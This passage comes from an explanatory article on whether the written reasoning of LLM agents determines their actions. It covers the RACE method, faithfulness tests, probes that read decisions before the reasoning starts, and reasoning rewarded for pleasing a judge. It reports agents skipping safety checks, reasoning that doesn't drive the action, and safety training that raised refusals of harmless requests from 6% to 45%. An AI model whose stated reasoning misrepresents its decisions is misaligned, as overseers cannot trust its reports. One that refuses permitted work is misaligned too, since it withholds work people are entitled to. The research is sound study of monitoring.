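RACE's success rates are within 1.4 points of those from ordinary training on all four sets, and each difference is less than one standard error. Nearly all the improvement over the untrained model comes from training on the tasks. RACE's contribution is to get the same results with fewer tokens.

AdaptThink scored higher than RACE on AppWorld, 68.72% to 65.13%. The difference is 21 of 585 tasks, about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be chance. AdaptThink also used 25% more reasoning tokens there. AppWorld had only 147 training tasks, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that this made reinforcement learning less stable. On ScienceWorld and WebShop, RACE led by almost nine points, which is much less likely to be chance. It is unclear from the description of the AdaptThink agent whether it began, like RACE,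 by imitating DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If it didn't, the different starting point could account for some of that lead.

The savings don't all come from skipping turns.

| After RACE training | Turns without reasoning | Tokens per block, imitation only | Tokens per block, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 69.7% | 132 | 273 |
| WebShop | 55.7% | 144 | 101 |
| AppWorld | 52.2% | 273 | 302 |
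| DeepSearch | 5.8% | 259 | 117 |

On ScienceWorld the agent skipped reasoning at more than two-thirds of its turns and wrote longer blocks at the others, as one would expect if it saved its reasoning for hard moments. On DeepSearch it still reasoned at 94% of turns, and the reduction in reasoning came almost entirely from shorter blocks. Training the agent to close some blocks immediately may have made it close the others sooner.

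Rewarding success alone didn't keep the agents skipping reasoning at some turns. When the researchers followed RACE's imitation stage with ordinary GRPO, reasoning on AppWorld grew from 3,330 tokens to 8,574, and success rose by four points. This fits the argument of Zhai and colleagues, who studied surplus reasoning in mathematics, that pressure to be brief has to come from something other than the reward for correct answers. But the output of RAGEN's agents shrank without any such pressure, which their argument doesn't explain.

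Leaving removable blocks out of the GRPO update had mixed effects. Without this step, the agent used only 609 tokens on ScienceWorld and did almost as well, at 72.95%, so the full method was more elaborate than that task required. On WebShop, the agent trained without this step cut its reasoning to 124 tokens but scored 7.4 points lower. On AppWorld and DeepSearch, it solved fewer tasks and wrote more.

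Prompting had little effect here, as in the Crafter experiments. Telling the untrained model that it could skip reasoning lowered its token count on ScienceWorld by 4%, and giving it a think tool raised the count by 10%. Stronger models reason sparingly without this training. On AppWorld, GPT-5.5 at its medium setting solved 91% of the tasks with about 1,000 reasoning tokens per task, roughly half as many as RACE used.

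These figures cover only reasoning tokens. An agent also reads its context and writes its actions at every turn, so an 80% cut in reasoning reduces total token use by less than 80%. Reasoning can also save as many tokens as it uses by reducing the number of turns, as it nearly did for the orchestrator in the study by Żywot and colleagues.

### Better actions that the test can't see

RACE tests whether the agent would still take the same action without its reasoning. It can't show whether more or different reasoning would have led to a better action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent chooses action A with a probability of 0.95 whether or not it writes its usual short block, and that A succeeds 60% of the time. A careful new plan would lead to action B, which succeeds 80% of the time. Because the likelihood of A doesn't fall when the block is removed, the test marks the block as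 removable. The planning advantage at the same turn is close to 0.2, because it compares future rewards instead of the probability of a past action.

Skipping reasoning is a particular problem for safety checks. An agent that reasons "the size and price are right, so I can buy" takes the same action as one that buys without looking. RACE learns to skip only from successful attempts, in which the product was usually right, so the check will often look unnecessary. The agent may then learn not to make it, and miss the rare case where the size is wrong. But it can also learn to resume reasoning when something on the page looks odd. In a WebShop example from Cheng and colleagues, the trained agent opened a product without reasoning, but started again when it found nothing in the description about the chocolates being individually wrapped. Success rates that match those of ordinary training also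 suggest that agents rarely drop a check they need on these tasks, but an average could hide a few serious mistakes.

The test averages over tokens, so it can also miss a change in one important token of a long action. In a 100-token function call, the probability of the token that selects an email's recipient could fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and the call would still pass. In a one-token action, the same threshold would allow a fall only to about 0.989. The test can also keep a block unnecessarily, because the likelihood of the original action falls if, without the block, the agent would have chosen an equally good action or worded the same one differently.

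A more direct test would start from the same turn many times, with and without new reasoning, and run each attempt to the end. This would estimate the planning advantage itself, but four attempts of each kind at every turn of a 20-turn task would require 160 partial attempts. A smaller version could test only the turns that RACE marks as removable and that come just before an action the agent can't undo, such as a purchase. No independent test of RACE seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

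## What the reasoning reveals about the action

RACE deletes a reasoning block when the agent would probably have taken the same actions without it. The same test is useful to someone reading a transcript to find out why an agent bought the wrong shirt. If the agent would have bought the shirt without the reasoning block, the block doesn't explain the purchase, however sensible it looks.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

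Researchers often call an agent interpretable because it reasons in ordinary language. "Interpretable" can mean that a person can follow the reasoning, that the reasoning describes the situation correctly, or that the reasoning determined the action. The last property is called *faithfulness*, and reasoning can have the first two without it.

In the Sokoban turn from the start of the article, the agent described the grid, planned its pushes and moved Up, Left, Up, Right. Its reasoning is easy to follow, and all of it is true. Suppose the agent has trained on this grid hundreds of times, and researchers replace the reasoning block without changing the grid. The probabilities in this example are invented.

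| Text in the reasoning block | Probability of Up, Left, Up, Right |
|---|---|
| The agent's own plan | 0.99 |
| Nothing | 0.99 |
| A plan for the mirror image of the grid, with the target on the left | 0.99 |

An agent playing a game on a grid can write a plan but choose its moves from memory, so the plan has no effect on them. Its reply looks exactly like that of an agent that needed the plan. In other cases the reasoning is wrong but does affect the moves, because the agent writes something false about the grid and then acts on it.

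### Editing thoughts and imitating them

In 2022, Yao and colleagues claimed that people could read ReAct's thoughts to "understand the decision basis of model actions". They labelled invented facts in the thoughts by hand, which tested whether the thoughts were accurate but not whether they determined the model's actions. They came closer to testing the latter in one ALFWorld game, which the agent had lost after writing a false statement at step 17. When a person deleted that statement and added hints to a thought at step 23, the agent won.

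The example shows that changing an agent's thoughts can change what it does. Without the edits, a person would have had to type dozens of actions to get the same result. But the person made two edits, so we can't credit the success to removing the false sentence alone. The hints might also have worked just as well in the instructions. Yao and colleagues left a systematic study for later.

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained an agent to imitate thoughts as well as actions. They generated a million training trajectories by having a hand-coded solver play BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, keys and locked doors. Fixed rules translated the solver's internal state into thoughts such as "open red door to explore". Hu and Clune hope eventually to use videos of people talking while they work instead.

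The agent was a small network trained from scratch, with one part that writes the thought $z_t$ and another that chooses the action $a_t$. With $m$ for the mission and $o_{\le t}$ for the observations so far, training minimizes

$$-\sum_t \Big[\alpha \log \pi_u(z_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, z_{<t}) + \log \pi_l(a_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, z_t)\Big], \qquad \alpha = 2.$$

The agent learned faster and ended up performing better than one trained on the same actions without thoughts. It also wrote down nearly all its actions, other than walking, in its thoughts before taking them, even on levels much harder than those in training. This let Hu and Clune forbid certain actions, such as picking up a ball, and halt the agent whenever it wrote that it was about to take one. Doing so prevented almost all the forbidden actions.

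An agent's thoughts can announce an action without guiding it, since both parts of the network see the observations and could reach the same choice separately. Hu and Clune found better evidence of influence when they replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's. The agent then played almost perfectly on even the hardest levels, so its action part was using the thoughts it received.

The training data helped because each thought in it described the state that actually drove the solver's next moves. A person's running commentary may not describe what drives their actions, and Hu and Clune list "false yet persuasive rationalizations" among the human flaws an agent might copy.

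The researchers also read the agent's thoughts to find out why an early version kept switching between wrong plans. That version had received only perfect thoughts in training, so it had never practised recovering from a bad one. They fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training.

### False reasoning and a solved puzzle

In RAGEN's appendix, Wang and colleagues print a game on the same Sokoban grid that the agent wins while misdescribing the board.

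| Turn | What the agent wrote (paraphrased) | What was true | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have reached the target on the right and need to push it | The target was two rows up, and targets can't move | Right, Right, Up | Two bumps into a wall, then the box moves up beside the target |
| 2 | I need to push the box on the left | The box was directly above the agent | Left, Left, Up | The agent ends up to the left of the box |
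| 3 | I need to push the box on the right | The box was to the right | Right, Right, Up | The box reaches the target |

Wang and colleagues use the game to show how an outcome reward can reinforce bad reasoning, but the game is less clear as evidence about faithfulness. In every turn, the agent names a direction and its first two moves go in that direction. Its reasoning misdescribes the board but may well have determined the moves, which nobody tested by changing the text.

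In another transcript in the appendix, the action does not match the reasoning. A half-billion-parameter shopping agent, asked for pillows in "beige latte", wrote on its ninth turn that it was looking for beige pillows and then clicked on black.

### Right reasoning and the wrong action

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs. Their model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, played 64 bandit games of 50 choices each. The prompt told it to use a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each option a score. In its usual form, the score is

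$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the option's average reward so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the player has tried it, and $t$ counts all the choices. The second term is a bonus for options with few tries. An untried option has an infinite score, so it comes first.

The model had to write out the method, calculate the scores and then act on them. Schmied and colleagues counted its reasoning as correct if the option it scored highest was the right one, which happened 87% of the time. After correct reasoning, the model chose that option only 21% of the time, and chose the best of the options it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

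The count doesn't require the model to name its choice in words, so the model may have misread its own scores rather than ignored them. It seems to have had trouble with options it hadn't tried. When the researchers made it try every option once at the start, it played almost as well as UCB.

They also used reinforcement learning to train the 2-billion-parameter version with and without reasoning, on games with ten options. The model trained without reasoning barely matched an untrained model that reasoned. One likely reason is that models explore less when they don't reason. Without reasoning, untrained models of all sizes tried only a quarter of the ten options, while with reasoning the smallest tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%.

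However, when the 2-billion-parameter model learned by imitating 32,000 games played by UCB, it came close to UCB's performance with or without reasoning. Good examples made written reasoning unnecessary, as in RAGEN's imitation experiment on Sokoban. Schmied and colleagues also state that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but their main text measures that gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, and the models they trained were the two smaller ones.

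Phone-operating agents have a similar problem. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the action an agent took at each step with the action its reasoning implied.

| | Action correct | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning implies the correct action | Ideal | Execution gap |
| Reasoning implies something else | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

In a hypothetical example, the reasoning and the action are both right in 60% of steps, only the reasoning is right in 15% (the execution gap), only the action is right in 5% (the reasoning gap), and both are wrong in 20%. The reasoning is then right 75% of the time and the action 65%. In 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset tested, the reasoning was right more often than the action. Larger models had smaller gaps, but even with 72 billion parameters the execution gap was above 10%.

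In some of the other combinations, the agents more often took the correct action after reasoning that pointed to a different one. Dong and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts from screen to action that the agents learned in training.

A second model, an 8-billion-parameter phone agent, judged which action the reasoning implied. It also saw the screen, because a phrase such as "click the confirm button below" doesn't give a position. But if the reasoning is vague, a good judge may find the right button from the screen alone, and the reasoning will be counted as implying the correct action when it didn't. The judge mostly agreed with human labels on a sample of 1,800 steps, but running it with an empty reasoning block would show how much it relies on the text.

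A mismatch between reasoning and action is good evidence that the reasoning didn't determine the action, but a match is much weaker evidence that it did. The agent in the invented Sokoban example would count as ideal at every step.

### Changing the reasoning and watching the action

The direct way to test faithfulness is to hold the context $x$ fixed, replace the reasoning $z$ with other text $z'$, and measure how the probability of the original action changes:

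$$\Delta = \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z) - \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z').$$

Researchers can replace an agent's reasoning with an empty block, as in test-time removal, or with a row of dots of the same length, which tests whether the agent needs only the extra computation. They can also change one statement, such as "right" to "left", or paste in reasoning written for another situation. If the action changes to match the new text, the content of the reasoning affects the action.

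If an agent's action stays the same after its reasoning is edited, the result is harder to interpret. An agent that notices a planted mistake and corrects it will look unfaithful, even though it has read the text carefully. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) addresses this in a test that edits a model's intermediate results. In some versions, the prompt includes a warning that someone may have changed these results and an instruction to give them priority over the original input. Even when the action follows the edited text, this shows only that the text influenced it, and the text may still leave out other influences.

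*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) points out that most work on faithfulness concerns language models in general, not agents. One exception is *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), which tested an agent that manages files. The agent has to archive the unlocked log files without touching a locked one. It sees the state of every lock at the start, but after that it learns only that a background program has switched a file's lock, not whether the file is now locked or unlocked. The whole history of events stays in the prompt, but the agent has to combine events from several turns to know whether a file is safe to move. For example, a file that started unlocked and has switched twice is unlocked again.

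| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that hit a locked file, without reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Attempts that hit a locked file, with reasoning | 1.4–2.3% | 3.4–4.8% |

Mouseli and Moayedi then took 400 saved prompts per model and replaced the reasoning with dots, with reasoning from another episode, or with an empty block followed by an accurate table of every file's lock and location. None of these gave the benefit of the model's own reasoning, so extra computation was not enough in this task. The result for the table is surprising, because the table contains all the facts. Perhaps the agent also has to write out what follows from them before it acts.

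In another test, the agent received reasoning written for a history that differed from its own in a single lock. The agent acted on this reasoning even when its own history contradicted it, so the reasoning text determined the action, at least for this decision.

The text also helped explain mistakes. In 75 test cases, an unlocked file became locked just before the agent's move. Qwen3-8B moved it anyway in 21 cases, and each time it had written that the file was unlocked. All 21 files had also switched earlier, so the researchers suspected that the model was confusing the new announcement with an old one. They numbered the announcements and added a sentence explaining that each was a separate event. In a rerun, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13.

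This is the best evidence so far that an agent's reasoning can explain its actions, although it comes from two fairly small models and a task built to require step-by-step tracking.

### Decisions that come before the reasoning

Other experiments suggest that a model has often made its choice before it starts to write. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tried to predict whether two open reasoning models would call a tool. They used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, trained on the model's internal state just before the first word of reasoning. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that didn't, the probe scored the tool-call case higher more than 90% of the time.

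A probe's prediction alone doesn't show that the model has decided. If no available tool fits the request, the probe may be detecting that fact, which the model would later use in its reasoning. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives some support to this reading. It found that agents' internal states show whether a tool is needed even when the agents act otherwise.

Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the models' internal state as they ran. They took the average state before a tool call, subtracted the average state before a decision not to call one, and added a multiple of the difference. The largest multiple reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first. A similar change based on an unrelated distinction reversed none.

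In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it can't play music and declines. When the researchers intervene, it again notes that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then argues that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and does so. It describes the request and the tool correctly, but nothing in its reasoning shows that the intervention caused the call.

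That doesn't mean the reasoning had no effect. The researchers kept up the push while the model was writing, so it could have worked partly by changing the text. In one test, it turned 62% of refusals to use a tool into calls when Qwen3-4B reasoned, but only 29% when it didn't. (Longer replies also give the push more time to act, which could account for some of the difference.)

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, June 2026) examines a similar question about safety decisions, in which a model either refuses a request or complies. The researchers tested four open reasoning models on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted the outcome with up to 88% accuracy, adjusted for how common each outcome was.

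They also cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight final responses from each. They measured disagreement among the responses as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the responses agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, so the opening had mostly fixed the outcome. An opening that leads to the same decision 95% of the time would score 0.19.

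Much of the later text looked like deliberation but had little effect on the final decision. In 15% to 34% of samples, the model switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the decision. When a switch did affect the decision, it nearly always did so in the direction the text suggested.

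Ri and colleagues used single requests and note that they didn't study multi-turn behaviour. An agent receives new information every turn, which might change a decision it would otherwise have kept. Mouseli and Moayedi saw this happen when a lock changed, and their agents responded much more reliably when they reasoned at that turn.

### Why harder tasks may make reasoning more informative

Some researchers argue that reasoning is more trustworthy on difficult tasks because the model can't do without it. If a problem takes more calculation than the model can do before it answers, the model has to write down intermediate results that it can build on and readers can see. In the earlier test with four-digit numbers, for example, Qwen2.5-7B rarely got the total right without the intermediate sums.

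This would explain why the experiments disagree. A model can often tell from the prompt alone whether a tool fits or a request is harmful, but it can't easily track a series of lock changes that way. Ri and colleagues also cite two other 2026 studies in which probes could read the final answer early for easy questions, but much less well for hard ones.

The argument has limits. A task that forces one model to write out its steps may be easy for a stronger one, so the written steps could become less informative as models improve. A model might also need the extra tokens but not their meaning. Mouseli and Moayedi cite earlier work in which filler tokens sometimes replaced real reasoning, although filler dots didn't help in their own task.

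Even reasoning the model needs may leave out part of the explanation of its action. The file agent's text shows which files it believes are unlocked, because it can't act safely without working that out. It doesn't need to write down why it moves one unlocked file before another, and any reason it gives could be an afterthought.

### What happens when training rewards the content

An obvious way to get better explanations is to reward them. But suppose that a reward $C(z)$ depends only on the content of the reasoning. Its average value is

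$$\mathbb{E}[C(z)] = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, C(z),$$

and the probability of the action given the reasoning, $\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)$, doesn't appear. Such a reward can make the text more accurate, or merely more pleasing to the judge, as with the stock phrases of VAGEN's agents. It gives the model no direct reason to base its actions on the text. It may do so indirectly if better reasoning leads to better actions, because the reward for success then strengthens the connection.

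The most direct evidence comes from Ri and colleagues, who examined six methods for training models to reason more carefully about safety. The methods changed behaviour a great deal, often by making models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. One method reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 87% to 31%, but it also raised the model's refusal of harmless ones from 6% to 45%.

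The researchers then counted how often a change of direction in the reasoning affected the decision. Methods that trained a model on its own reasoning reduced the number of changes that affected the decision. Methods that used reasoning from elsewhere kept that number about the same but removed many changes that had no effect. Neither kind consistently made the reasoning more decisive. These results also cover only single requests, and the methods mostly taught models to imitate examples instead of rewarding the content directly.

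Training can also improve reasoning and action without making the action follow from the reasoning. In the study of phone agents, one model had the best scores for both on a set of Chinese apps that resembled its training data. It still often took the right action after reasoning that implied a different one.

A different approach is to train models to act on their written reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* uses preference training to teach a model to follow its intermediate results even after someone has edited them. This would make the text a better guide to what the model does next. It could also make an agent's mistakes more harmful, because an agent that always follows its written reasoning will follow it even when the reasoning is wrong, as the file agents did when the reasoning contradicted their own history.
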